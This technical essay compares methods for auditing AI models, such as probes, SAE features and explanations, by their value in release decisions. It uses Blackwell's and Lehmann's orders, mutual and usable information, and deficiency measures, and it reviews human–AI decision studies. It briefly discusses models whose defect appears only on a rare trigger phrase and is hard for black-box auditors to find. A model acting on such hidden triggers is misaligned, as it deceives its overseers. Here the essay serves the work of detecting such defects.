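A model can have more than one kind of defect, so the state may have more than two values. A ROC curve is then not enough to compare the methods, but the garbling condition is still a set of linear equations. The unknowns are the probabilities M(k | j), which must be nonnegative, add up to 1 for each outcome j, and reproduce Q(k | s) for every outcome k and state s. Linear programming is a standard way to solve such problems, and DeGroot and Fienberg mention it as a test for refinement. With four states, 20 outcomes for the first method and 10 for the second, there are 200 unknowns and 60 equations, which is a small problem for a computer.

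The solver either finds a recipe or proves that there is none. If there is none, the proof gives weights like those in the hyperplane argument, and these define a decision problem in which the second method is worth more. The auditor can then consider whether anyone is likely to face a decision like that.

Comparing the states two at a time is not enough. Suppose a model may be sound, have defect X or have defect Y. A specific method gives separate alarms for the two defects, and a general method only flags a model or clears it. In each kind of model, their results have these frequencies:

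| | Sound | Defect X | Defect Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific method: no alarm | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Specific method: X alarm | 25% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Specific method: Y alarm | 25% | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| General method: flag | 30% | 60% | 60% |

The specific method is better for an auditor concerned only with defect X. If the auditor holds every model with an X alarm and one in fifteen of the others, there are 30% false alarms, as with the general method, but the auditor catches 65% of the defective models instead of 60%. The same is true for Y. The general method doesn't help tell X from Y, so the specific method is better in all three comparisons between two states. But an auditor who wants to catch 60% of the models with each defect using the specific method must hold 80% of the models with either alarm, which gives 40% false alarms. The general method catches the same share with only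 30%, so the general method is not a garbling of the specific one.

*Blackwell Boundaries* (2026) analyses a family of cases like this and attributes them to limited capacity, because improvements in detecting different failures compete for the same outcomes of the original signal. DeGroot and Fienberg had looked for a set of two-way comparisons that would guarantee refinement with three or more outcomes, but reported finding none.

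A weaker order may be enough when the states run from better to worse, such as no defect, a mild defect and a severe defect, and the actions have a matching order, such as general release, release to vetted users and no release. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) describes an order that Lehmann introduced in 1988 for decisions in which stronger actions are more valuable in worse states. Lehmann's order allows the noise in a garbling to differ between states, within limits, so it can rank some pairs of signals that Blackwell's order leaves unranked.

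### Which explanations dominate which

Some pairs of explanation methods can be ranked without measurement, because one is a garbling of the other by design. A list of a model's five most important SAE features, in order of importance, dominates a list of the top three, since a reader can ignore the last two. If the list were unordered, the reader couldn't tell which three to keep. Similarly, a full report dominates a summary written from it, a probe's probability dominates a pass or fail mark that depends only on whether the probability exceeds 50%, and the results of a hundred test prompts dominate the results of the first ten.

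Dominance includes ties, so a larger explanation may not justify the extra resources it takes. Guo and colleagues ran the audit for toxic training data with explanations that showed one to five SAE features. The value to an ideal auditor rose up to three features, then levelled off about 4% below the maximum that the available information could provide. Liang gives a simpler example of a tie. Two states are equally likely, both mistakes are equally bad, and a test is right three times out of four. After one result, the auditor's belief in the state it indicates is 75%. A second, independent run will either raise this to 90% or return it to 50%. In neither case would the auditor gain by changing the decision, so the second run adds no value here, even though two runs dominate one.

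These relations hold only if the smaller explanation contains nothing from outside the larger one. If the person summarising a report has also worked with the model and draws on that experience, an auditor may learn something from the summary that isn't in the report. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information*, make the same distinction for training data. Deleting examples may improve test scores, but it can make the dataset more informative about the true parameters of the model researchers want to fit only if an outside signal of quality helps determine which examples to delete.

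The ranking also depends on which version of a method's output the auditor sees. A's flags dominate D's flags, but D's full output may be a page of prose that the auditor reduces to a flag, and A need not dominate that page.

Two methods developed independently have no such relation by design, and it would take some luck for one to dominate the other. For methods with two outcomes, the better one has to raise the odds of a defect more when it gives a flag and lower them more when it gives an all-clear. A flag from A multiplies the odds by 8, and an all-clear multiplies them by 0.22. For D the figures are 2.1 and 0.25, so A is better on both. A method with figures of 5 and 0.1 would neither dominate A nor be dominated by it.

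Dominance can fail in more ways when outputs are richer, and a single rare outcome is enough. Suppose a poor method finds nothing in 99% of defective models, but in the other 1% finds evidence that never occurs in a sound model. A can't dominate it, because A's flags are never conclusive and adding noise can't make them so. Prose explanations and SAE features may well produce such evidence occasionally, for instance by revealing a defect that nobody had thought to train a probe for. But the probe may be far more reliable for the defect it was built to detect, in which case neither method dominates the other.

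## When neither method is better for every decision

Method B flags 95% of defective models and 40% of sound ones. It has the same false-alarm rate as D but misses only a third as many defects, and no garbling of A can reproduce it. A is not a garbling of B either. With the prior still at 10%, the two methods have these values in the release decision:

| Cost ratio | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
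| 2 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 18 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.04 |

When a missed defect is 10 times as bad as holding back a sound model, an auditor who follows B loses 0.36 from sound models held back and 0.05 from missed defects. The total loss of 0.41 is better than the 0.90 from holding back every model, but worse than the 0.29 from following A. When a missed defect is 50 times as bad, B's loss from missed defects rises to 0.25 and its total to 0.61, while A is no better than holding back every model.

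The reversal occurs because the two methods' results change the auditor's belief by different amounts. A flag raises the probability of a defect to 47% if it comes from A, but only to 21% if it comes from B. An all-clear lowers it to 0.9% if it comes from B, but only to 2.4% if it comes from A. At a cost ratio of 50, the auditor's decision switches at a probability just under 2%, and only an all-clear from B lowers the probability below that. The ROC curves cross at a false-alarm rate of about 36% and a detection rate of about 86%. A's curve is higher at lower false-alarm rates, and B's is higher beyond that point.

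The crossover at a cost ratio of 18 depends on the prior. Following B instead of A means holding an extra 30% of the sound models and catching an extra 15% of the defective ones. For a prior π and cost ratio r, the extra false alarms cost 0.3(1 − π) and the extra detections save 0.15πr. So following B is better when the cost ratio times the prior odds of a defect, r × π/(1 − π), is more than 2.

### Why counting bits does not settle it

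One possible way to compare the methods is by how much information each gives the auditor. The standard measure in information theory is mutual information, the average reduction in entropy when the auditor sees the signal. If the probability of a defect is p, the entropy in bits is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 when p is one half and 0 when the auditor is certain.

At a prior of 10%, the entropy is 0.469 bits. It rises to 0.998 after a flag from A and falls to 0.164 after an all-clear, for an average of 0.306, so A provides about 0.16 bits of information. The average after B's results is 0.377, so B provides about 0.09 bits. A is much more informative by this measure, but only B is useful at a cost ratio of 50.

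Changing the prior does not help, because A carries more bits than B at every prior strictly between 0 and 1. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, call a signal with this property "more capable". A signal that dominates another carries at least as many bits, but they stress that the converse fails, as it does here, since A does not dominate B.

They also give an example with a wider gap, in which three states have probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. One action has a payoff of 1 in the second state, the other has a payoff of 1 in the third, and all other payoffs are 0. With a signal that carries 0.66 bits, the agent's expected payoff is 3/8, the same as if it had no signal and always took the first action. A different signal that carries only 0.31 bits raises the expected payoff to 1/2. Much of the information in the first signal is about whether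 the first state holds, and the agent's choice doesn't affect the payoff in that state.

Because A carries more bits than B, B cannot dominate A, but the difference in bits is not enough to conclude that A is the method to choose.

### Restricting the decisions

Blackwell's order leaves A and B unranked because it places one method above another only if that method is at least as good for every decision, including many that no auditor will face. An auditor who can rule out some of those decisions may be able to rank the two methods. At a 10% prior, A is at least as good as B for cost ratios up to 18, and B is at least as good as A for ratios of 18 or more. An auditor who is sure that the ratio is between 5 and 15 should choose A and doesn't need a more precise estimate.

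Uncertainty about the prior narrows the range in which this works. If the prior may be anywhere from 5% to 20%, the crossover may be anywhere from 38 down to 8. A is the safe choice only below 8, and B only above 38. In between, the auditor has to learn more about the prior or the stakes. The ranking also stops holding if someone later uses the same method for a decision outside the range, as might happen when a developer tests a model for recipe suggestions and then sells it to a bank.

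*Entropy and the Value of Information for Investors*, by Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano, restricts the decisions in another way and gets a complete ranking. It considers an investor who fears ruin and can choose only among investments that offer no riskless profit. One signal ranks above another if the investor would buy it at every price at which they would buy the other. For a given prior, this ranking matches ranking by the reduction in entropy, so A ranks above B. But the result does not cover the release decision, because an auditor facing a cost ratio of 50 would pay up to 0.29 for B and nothing for A.

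For states that run from better to worse, Lehmann's order restricts the form of the decision rather than its stakes. The decision must be monotone, meaning that if a stronger action beats a weaker one in some state, it also beats it in every worse state. A more alarming result from the method must also always shift the odds toward the worse of any two states. The noise that turns the better method into the worse one may then differ between states, but it must push results toward alarm more in better states and toward reassurance more in worse ones, so it can only weaken the connection between results and states.

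For example, suppose a model can be sound, mildly defective or severely defective. Method F flags 10% of sound models, 50% of mildly defective ones and 90% of severely defective ones. Method G flags the same share of defective models but 20% of sound ones, as if one in nine of F's all-clears for sound models had become a flag. G seems worse, and Lehmann's order ranks F above it. Blackwell's order does not, because it would require G to be a garbling of F, and a garbling has to add the same noise in every state.

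G is better for deciding which models to repair. Suppose the three states are equally likely, and that repairing a mildly defective model gains 2, while repairing a sound model or a severely defective one, which can't be fixed, loses 1. Among the models F clears, the gains and losses cancel (0.5 × 2 − 0.9 − 0.1 = 0), and the same is true among those it flags, so F has no value for this decision. Repairing only the models G clears yields 0.5 × 2 − 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.1, or about 0.033 per model after dividing by the three equally likely states. G does better because its extra false alarms prevent some sound models from being repaired needlessly. Lehmann's order therefore justifies choosing F to decide how widely to release a model, but not to decide which models to repair.

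The order cannot rank A and B because, as *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* notes, it coincides with Blackwell's when there are only two states. With more states it is fairly easy to check, because a 2007 result by Jewitt reduces it to Blackwell comparisons between pairs of states, which can be made by comparing a few ROC curves.

A comparison that relies on ordered results is harder to apply to explanations whose contents have no natural order. A probe's score runs from reassuring to alarming, but a page of prose or a list of SAE features does not. An auditor who condenses the page to a risk rating is then comparing ratings, not explanations. Even when two methods both give ordered results, those results may not fit on one scale. *Complementary Information Sources* (Wang, 2026) gives a case with three ordered states where one method's high signal has probabilities of 20%, 50%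 and 80%, and the other's has 10%, 60% and 90%. The second method's high signal is stronger evidence for the middle state over the lowest, but weaker evidence for the highest over the middle. An auditor who sometimes gets one method's results and sometimes the other's therefore cannot rank them all by how alarming they are.

### How much a substitution can cost

If neither method dominates, an auditor can still ask how much they could lose by using one in place of the other. To find out, they can use Le Cam's deficiency, which measures how well one method can imitate the other. Lucien Le Cam introduced it in 1964 in work on approximate sufficiency. For any garbling of A, the error in each state is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the garbled A and B give to any set of results. The best garbling is the one with the smallest error in its worst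 state, and that error is the deficiency.

An auditor with A can imitate B by keeping all of A's flags and also flagging 41% of the models A clears. This flags 88.2% of defective models and 46.8% of sound ones. Both rates are 6.8 percentage points from B's, and no other garbling of A has a smaller worst error. An auditor with B can best imitate A by keeping two thirds of B's flags. This flags 63.3% of defective models and 26.7% of sound ones, and both rates are 16.7 points from A's.

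Wang gives a proof that, if all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, each of these errors, or deficiencies, is the largest payoff advantage the other method can have across all decisions and priors. B's advantage over A is therefore at most 0.068, and A's advantage over B is at most 0.167. An auditor needs to know only the range of a decision's payoffs to apply these bounds, but they can be very loose. At a cost ratio of 50, the payoffs span 50 units, so the bound on B's advantage is 3.4, even though the auditor could limit the whole loss to 0.9 by holding every model.

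Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, propose a related measure for forecasts of a yes-or-no outcome, the informativeness gap. It is the largest payoff advantage of one forecaster over another across all decisions in which, for each action, the payoffs under the two outcomes differ by at most 1. The frequency of the outcome stays fixed. For well-calibrated forecasters, they prove that

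gap of A over B = 2 × max over t of [S_A(t) − S_B(t)], with S(t) = E[max(t − p, 0)]

where p is the forecast and t runs over the possible switching beliefs. An auditor's posteriors are well calibrated by construction, so the formula applies to A and B. The posterior after A's results is 0.024 with probability 0.83 and 0.471 with probability 0.17. After B's it is 0.009 with probability 0.545 and 0.209 with probability 0.455. The difference S_A − S_B is largest at t = 0.209, where it is 0.153 − 0.109, so the gap of A over B is 0.089. In the other direction the largest difference is 0.008, at t = 0.024, and the gap of B over A is 0.016.

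The limit on payoffs accounts for much of A's apparent superiority on these figures, where its largest advantage over B is more than five times B's largest advantage over A. In the decisions that produce these two advantages, the losses from the two mistakes add up to 2. The release decision instead sets the loss from holding a sound model at 1 and lets the loss from a missed defect grow with the cost ratio, r. Fitting that decision under the limit requires multiplying its payoffs by 2/(1 + r), which shrinks B's advantage at a ratio of 50 from 0.29 to 0.011. In the original units, B's largest advantage over A is 0.34, at a ratio of 40.5, and A's largest advantage over B is 0.21, at a ratio of 3.8.

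Payoffs need some limit, because otherwise multiplying them all by a constant could make any advantage arbitrarily large. The auditor can convert the gap back to the original units by multiplying it by half the sum of the two losses. If holding a sound model costs a bank $1 million and releasing a defective one costs $50 million, choosing A over B loses at most 0.016 × 25.5, or about $0.41 million per model. The actual loss is $0.29 million. A small gap justifies a substitution only if the converted gap is less than what the substitution saves.

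Feng and colleagues tested the measure on four language models (GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen-Plus) that gave probabilities for rain and for changes in the price of Bitcoin. They compared six pairs of models on ten kinds of event, for a total of 60 comparisons. Exact dominance was rare. But in more than 80% of comparisons, one model was never worse by more than 0.05, and in essentially all of them, one was never worse by more than 0.1. In nearly 60%, the other model was worse by more than 0.1 for some decision, so most comparisons were not near-ties.

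In one comparison of rain forecasts, two common scores ranked Gemini and Qwen differently. Gemini had the better Brier score, which is the average squared error of the forecasts (0.232 against 0.252), while Qwen had a slightly lower calibration error (0.358 against 0.365). The gap was 0.215 for Gemini over Qwen and 0.082 for Qwen over Gemini, and Feng and colleagues conclude that the criterion favours Gemini. But Qwen was better at switching beliefs below about 50%, with its largest advantage at 23%, so someone who takes precautions at a 23% chance of rain would do better with Qwen. The same applies to an auditor worried about missed defects, because a high cost ratio means a low switching belief. With a tolerance of 0.05, this approach would also pick A over B, because 0.016 is below the tolerance and 0.089 is above it.

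These forecasters were badly calibrated, and the gap for such forecasters is calculated as if users take each probability at face value, so it penalises errors that an ideal auditor would correct. Correcting them in practice does not always help. Temperature scaling is a common adjustment that makes all of a model's forecasts more confident or all of them less confident. In nearly half of the cases, the original forecasts were better than the scaled ones by more than 0.05 for at least one decision.

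Estimating a gap also requires many cases with known answers, and halving the acceptable error quadruples the number needed. To tell a gap of 0.016 from zero, an auditor would need thousands of models known to be defective or sound.

### Averaging over decisions

Anyone who specifies how often each decision comes up can produce a complete ranking. Suppose half of the models an auditor checks have a cost ratio of 10 and half have a ratio of 50. B is then better, with an average value of 0.39 against 0.305 for A. If only a fifth of the models have the higher ratio, A is better, with 0.49 against 0.45. The two methods are equally good when about 29% of the models have the higher ratio.

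Common accuracy scores are averages of this kind, although the people who use them seldom choose the distribution. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) credits Schervish (1989) with showing that a proper scoring rule amounts to a weighted set of two-action decisions. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows that the Brier score weights all switching beliefs equally. Half of its weight therefore falls on switching beliefs above 50%, where a false alarm is worse than a missed defect. Only about 5% falls on cost ratios above 18, where B is better at a 10% prior. As these weights would suggest, A improves the Brier score by 0.028 and B by only 0.010.

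The logarithmic score gives a switching belief c a weight proportional to 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the constant that converts the weighted total into bits. For A and B, this total is their mutual information, 0.16 and 0.09 bits. The logarithmic score puts more weight on extreme stakes than the Brier score does, so B does relatively better on it but still scores lower than A. *Private Private Information* (2021) describes mutual information as the expected utility in one particular decision problem. Frankel and Kamenica (2019) call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news in some decision problem. An auditor given such a score can ask which decision problem it corresponds to and whether that problem resembles their own.

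The average depends on the units of loss as well as on how often each cost ratio occurs. In the example with equal shares, the loss from holding back a sound model is 1 whether the cost ratio is 10 or 50. If the auditor instead sets the loss from every missed defect at 1, the values become 0.061 for A and 0.049 for B at a ratio of 10, and 0 and 0.0058 at a ratio of 50. A's average is then 0.031 and B's is 0.027, so A now ranks higher with the same mix of cost ratios. A regulator who must prescribe one method for many developers has good reason to average, but has to defend a judgement about how much a false alarm at one firm matters compared with a false alarm at another.

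Averaging is unnecessary if the auditor can choose the method once the stakes are known. Using A at a cost ratio of 10 and B at a ratio of 50 gives an average of 0.45 in the original units, against 0.39 for B alone. Wang shows when having this choice makes a third method redundant. Suppose method C flags 87% of defective models and 25% of sound ones. C beats A at a cost ratio of 30 and B at a ratio of 10, so neither dominates it. But an auditor who tossed a coin between A and B would flag 87.5% of defective models and 25% of sound ones, which is slightly better than C. Picking the better of A and B for each decision is at least as good as tossing the coin, so the auditor never needs C. Wang proves that two methods make a third redundant in every decision only if some random choice between the two, with the auditor told which one was drawn, dominates the third.

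Using a different method for each decision takes extra resources, because the auditor must keep both methods ready. It also works only if each audit serves one decision. If a single audit has to inform both a public release and a sale to a bank, the auditor must either run both methods or weigh the two decisions against each other to choose one.

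## What an explanation adds for ideal and for limited auditors

The values so far compare a method with having no signal. An auditor who asks for an explanation usually has some evidence already, such as a prompt and the model's reply, so the explanation's value depends on how much it adds to that evidence. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal auditor often gains nothing from the explanation.

### The proof by garbling

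Let X be the model's input, Ŷ its output, and Z an explanation that a fixed procedure computes from the two. The proposition is that, in any decision problem, the best expected payoff with X, Ŷ and Z is the same as with X and Ŷ alone. To prove it, Guo and colleagues show that each of these two signals is a garbling of the other. An auditor who has X, Ŷ and Z can ignore Z, and an auditor who has only X and Ŷ can run the procedure to get Z. In symbols,

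P(x, ŷ, z | s) = P(z | x, ŷ, s) × P(x, ŷ | s)

where s is the state. The first factor on the right is 1 if z is the explanation the procedure gives for x and ŷ, and 0 otherwise. It is the same in every state, so anyone can add Z without looking at the state. By Blackwell's theorem, the two signals are then equally valuable.

Similarly, an ideal auditor who has the whole input doesn't need the output of a known model, because the output is a function of the input. A physician who could extract everything relevant from an X-ray would have no use for a model's diagnosis, let alone a heatmap of the pixels it was based on. Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who expects such explanations to help people assumes that people use the available information less than ideally.

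The procedure does not have to be deterministic. LIME alters inputs at random, so it may explain the same prediction in two different ways, but randomness unrelated to the state adds no information. The proof does assume that the auditor has the full input. If a model uses a patient's blood tests and the physician has seen only the X-ray, an explanation that mentions the blood tests could inform even an ideal physician. The proof also assumes that the explanation depends only on the input and the output, which can be false in audits.

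### When the state is a fact about the model

Hullman applies the result to the audit for toxic training data. She argues that explanations are functions of the model, so they can at most help someone extract what is already implicit in its inputs and outputs. This is correct when the state is a fact about the case, such as whether a hotel review is deceptive, because the model is the same either way. But in an audit the state is a fact about the model, so an explanation can depend directly on the state.

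In their version of this audit, Guo and colleagues trained one small language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones. They picked one at random to continue each test text, and the auditor had to judge whether that model's training data was toxic. Because the choice was random, the text alone carries no information about the state. The continuation may carry some, and the SAE features may carry more, because the two models can have different activations on a text even when they continue it identically. If the features do carry more, P(z | x, ŷ, s) depends on s, and the proof fails.

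Guo and colleagues do not discuss this exception, and the following example is not theirs. Suppose the two models are equally likely, and a correct verdict earns 1 point. The toxic model gives a rude continuation for 20% of texts and the clean model for 10%. An SAE feature for insults is active on 70% of texts in the toxic model and 20% in the clean one. These rates are the same for every text, and within each model, the feature's activity is independent of the continuation.

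An ideal auditor who has only the text will be right half the time. If the auditor also has the continuation, the best rule is to flag the model when the continuation is rude. This gives the right verdict for 20% of toxic models and 90% of clean ones, or 55% on average. Adding a heatmap computed from the text and the continuation leaves accuracy at 55%, as the proposition requires. But if the auditor can also see whether the insult feature is active, the best rule is to flag the model when it is active. This is right 75% of the time, 20 points more than an ideal auditor can achieve with the text and the continuation alone.

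The proof in the appendix to Guo and colleagues' paper fails at the step that treats every explanation as a deterministic function of the input and the prediction. This is reasonable for one known model, even when the explanation consists of SAE features, because the text determines the activations. With two possible models, the activations also depend on which model is running. The appendix does not specify which model's activations were used as input to the SAE. But three features gave an ideal auditor nearly all of the available value, which would be surprising if the features depended only on randomly assigned texts.

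Guo and colleagues estimate the available value from the texts, but their procedure groups each text only with others that share its output and have similar explanations. A text's group therefore carries information about its explanation. This makes the garbling relation hold by construction in their estimates, so the experiment does not test that relation, and its result does not show that the text contains the information.

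The experiment is also limited because each state contains only one model. Any difference between the two training runs can reveal which model is running, even if that difference has nothing to do with toxicity. An ideal auditor who had learned to recognise such a difference would score well here but might fail on a third model. Testing whether SAE features reveal toxic training in general would require many models of each kind, with some held out for the test.

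### What access to the internals is worth

An ideal auditor with white-box access can calculate every activation from the weights and the input, so the proposition still holds when the weights are added to what the auditor already has. A probe, SAE or description computed from those weights can add nothing for this auditor except information its makers brought in from elsewhere, such as labelled examples. But an ideal black-box auditor may gain a lot from the same explanation, because it reveals something about internals that auditor can't see.

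How much auditors gain depends on how many prompts they can try. Guo and colleagues' auditor judges each text separately, but in a real audit one model can answer many prompts. In the example above, an auditor could collect the model's continuations of 100 texts and flag it if at least 15 were rude. If the results for different texts are independent, the verdict will be right about 92% of the time. An auditor who reads the insult feature can reach the same accuracy with only seven texts, by flagging the model if the feature is active on at least four. White-box access therefore saves about 93 prompts here, which may be a very small benefit.

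An explanation helps much more if the defect appears only in response to a rare trigger. A black-box auditor might have to try millions of prompts to find a trigger phrase, while a feature related to the hidden behaviour might be active on ordinary text. However, such a feature may not exist, or no one may recognise it.

With unlimited prompts, a black-box auditor could in principle find any defect that consists of bad outputs, so examining the model's internals would only save effort. Internals might still be informative if the auditor wants to know how developers trained the model or why it gives its answers, since two models with the same outputs could differ in these respects.

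Some explanations that use only black-box access can also add information about a model. LIME, for example, collects the model's predictions for altered inputs. An ideal auditor who already knows the model learns nothing more from these predictions about whether a hotel review is deceptive. But the predictions do provide evidence, not contained in the original input and output, about whether the model relies on irrelevant words.

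### Information that a limited auditor can use

An ideal auditor could also work out everything the evidence implies, however much computation this took. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) drop this assumption. They give the example of intercepting an opponent's encrypted messages. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, so by the standard measure the encrypted messages contain as much information about the opponent's plans as the original text. Someone with limited computing power would much prefer the original text.

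Their definition starts with a set V of prediction rules that the observer can carry out. Each rule takes a piece of evidence and gives a probability for each possible state. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the average of −log f(s | e) under the best rule f in V, where f(s | e) is the probability the rule gives to the true state s on seeing evidence e. Usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty:

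usable information = H_V(state) − H_V(state | evidence)

The first term is the uncertainty under the best rule that ignores the evidence. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information. If V is smaller, usable information can be much lower, and processing the evidence can raise it, as decrypting the intercepted messages does. Processing cannot raise mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing like decryption makes existing information more usable without creating new information.

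For example, suppose a model advises a bank on loans and is equally likely to be sound or to have a defect that makes its advice depend on the applicant's name. An auditor has two applications that are identical except for the name. A defective model approves one and refuses the other, while a sound model gives both the same answer. In either case, each answer is equally likely to be an approval or a refusal. The pair of answers contains 1 bit of information about whether the model is defective, but an auditor who reads only one answer at a time can do no better than guess. If a tool prints "same" or "different", its output is a garbling of the two answers and adds nothing for an ideal auditor, but it raises the limited auditor's accuracy from 50% to 100%.

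Like mutual information, usable information in bits leaves out the payoffs. One can apply the same restriction to a decision problem by considering only the rules an auditor can carry out, then comparing the best expected payoff with and without the explanation. The comparison should also account for what the auditor already has. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional measure of this kind, which counts only the usable information that another source doesn't already provide.

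Fidelity scores can also be described as measures of usable information. Xu and colleagues show that for an observer who makes linear predictions and is scored by squared error, usable information equals the share of variance explained times the total variance. An SAE's variance explained similarly measures how much information its features provide about an activation to the decoder that reconstructs it. An auditor instead needs information about the state, in a form the auditor can use.

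Guo and colleagues describe several ways an agent can fall short of the ideal. A misinformed agent sees only a noisy version of the input, and an explanation can help by making the relevant part easier to read. A misoptimizing agent has the right beliefs but does not reliably choose the best action, and an explanation may help it judge when to follow the model's prediction. An uninformed agent does not know how inputs or predictions relate to the state, so it has no basis for judging a heatmap. It needs an explanation that gives information about the state directly, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

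Xu and colleagues require V to include rules that ignore the evidence, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. But people may not be able to ignore a misleading explanation once they have seen it, so explanations can make their decisions worse.

### Three values of an explanation

Since an ideal agent may gain nothing from an explanation that helps people, Guo and colleagues define three quantities:

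- The theoretical value is the input's value of information. It is a ceiling on what anyone could gain by using the input better, and it belongs to the task, so it is the same for every explanation method.
- The human-complementary value is the best expected payoff with the input minus the best expected payoff with only the decisions people made without the explanation. It measures what those decisions leave unused.
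- The behavioural value is the average payoff people get with the explanation minus the average payoff they get without it. A randomised experiment can estimate it, and it can be negative.

To compare explanation methods, they also calculate how much an ideal agent would gain from having the explanation alone, or from having it in addition to people's own decisions. These gains can be positive even when the proposition holds, because the agent here does not have the input.

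In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman recommends checking the theoretical value first, then the human-complementary value, and running an experiment only if both are high. If the theoretical value is low, a disappointing result is weak evidence against the explanation, because nobody could have gained much on that task.

The human-complementary value assumes an ideal reader of people's decisions, so it can be zero even when the people themselves have a great deal to gain. If they were wrong every time on a yes-or-no question, this reader could reverse every verdict and be right every time. Guo and colleagues point out that the behavioural value can exceed the theoretical value if people do worse without the explanation than they would by always choosing the best action under the prior. In that case, just telling them the prior might help.

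The theoretical value needs a different definition in the audit for toxic training data. The input is a randomly assigned text, so its true value is zero and it can't serve as an upper bound. The upper bound has to include the continuation and any internal activity the explanation uses.

Guo and colleagues applied these measures to earlier experiments and to their own audit, where a language model, Qwen3-14B, simulated the auditor. The behavioural values, in percentage points of accuracy, were as follows:

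| Task | Explanation | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Heatmap | 10 | 7 to 13 |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | 8 | 4 to 11 |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Random heatmap | 7 | 3 to 10 |
| Sentiment of book reviews | Four kinds | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | Four kinds | −2 to 0 | −3 to 1 |
| Toxic training data | One SAE feature | 0 | −1 to 1 |
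| Toxic training data | Three SAE features | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Toxic training data | Five SAE features | 4 | 3 to 5 |

For the sentiment tasks, the intervals in the table run from the lowest to the highest limit among the four kinds, rounded to whole points.

People were poor at detecting deception without help. Their unaided verdicts would have given an ideal reader only about a fifth of the theoretical value, which left plenty of room for improvement. But the random heatmap produced most of the real one's gain, even though it highlighted ten words chosen by chance, which add no information about deception to the review itself. Highlighting may make people read more carefully, or the gain may come from something else in how the experiment presented the task. Either way, we shouldn't credit all 10 points to the choice of words. The two heatmaps differ by 3 points, and their intervals overlap.

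In the sentiment tasks, some explanations carried useful information. For book reviews, one kind by itself gave an ideal agent about half of the theoretical value. But people had already used nearly all of that information in their unaided decisions, so the explanation could add little. Guo and colleagues note that a pilot study without explanations would have shown this in advance.

A calculation with chest X-rays gave the opposite pattern. The theoretical value of the X-rays for a biopsy decision was about 0.12, a quarter of the best payoff without any signal, and the human-complementary value was about the same. The physicians' decisions therefore seemed to capture almost none of the X-rays' value, although those decisions were inferred from radiology reports by a fixed rule. The explanations contained little of the missing information, so to benefit from them, a physician would have to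 use them to get more information from the X-ray.

In the toxic-data audit, the simulated auditor kept improving with a fourth and fifth SAE feature, although these were redundant for an ideal auditor. They may have helped by repeating a clue in another form. Even with five features, the simulated auditor fell well short of the ceiling.

The instructions may explain part of that shortfall. Hullman argues that a study must tell participants every part of the decision problem, since otherwise they may be solving a different one. The prompts for the simulated auditor asked whether the model was "toxic/harmful", but did not explain that half of the texts came from a model with toxic training data or how the answers would be scored. The prompt with SAE features also began by calling the auditor a model security analyst, while the prompt without them did not. This probably made little difference,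 since the auditor gained nothing from a single feature even with that introduction.

### How people decide with explanations

Few experiments measure all three values, but many test how well people decide with help from AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison. This finding comes from comparing experiments that also differed in their tasks and participants, so it is weaker evidence about explanations than a randomised trial of one explanation.

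The analysis does suggest that people benefit from AI when they can tell which of its answers to trust. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, an AI system was 73% accurate both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. People alone were 55% accurate on the reviews, and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave. On the birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when the AI is wrong. An auditor who can't judge a model unaided may also struggle to judge an explanation of it.

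People may be able to learn this skill. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind these results. In only 10 of them did any participants find out whether their answers were right. When participants got both explanations and this feedback, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone, by 0.30 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. The positive estimate is based on only 24 results, and its interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero.

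None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so something else about the studies could explain the difference. If feedback is the cause, it matters for release decisions, where auditors may not find out for years whether they were right. Practising on models with planted behaviours would give them immediate feedback, though the skill might not carry over to defects that arise naturally.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* tests whether fidelity predicts usefulness. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) asked 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, to classify cases as risky or not, and collected 3,735 reviews. Participants saw a model's risk score, with or without an explanation based on Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the prediction when it is added to every possible combination of the other features. The researchers compared eight variants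 of the explanation, which differ in what they substitute for the features left out.

No variant reliably improved accuracy. The estimated odds of a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds without an explanation, but these estimates are imprecise. For the most promising variant, a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.8 to 1.7. If analysts were right 80% of the time without an explanation, that interval would correspond to an accuracy between 77% and 87% with one, so the study rules out neither a useful effect nor a harmful one.

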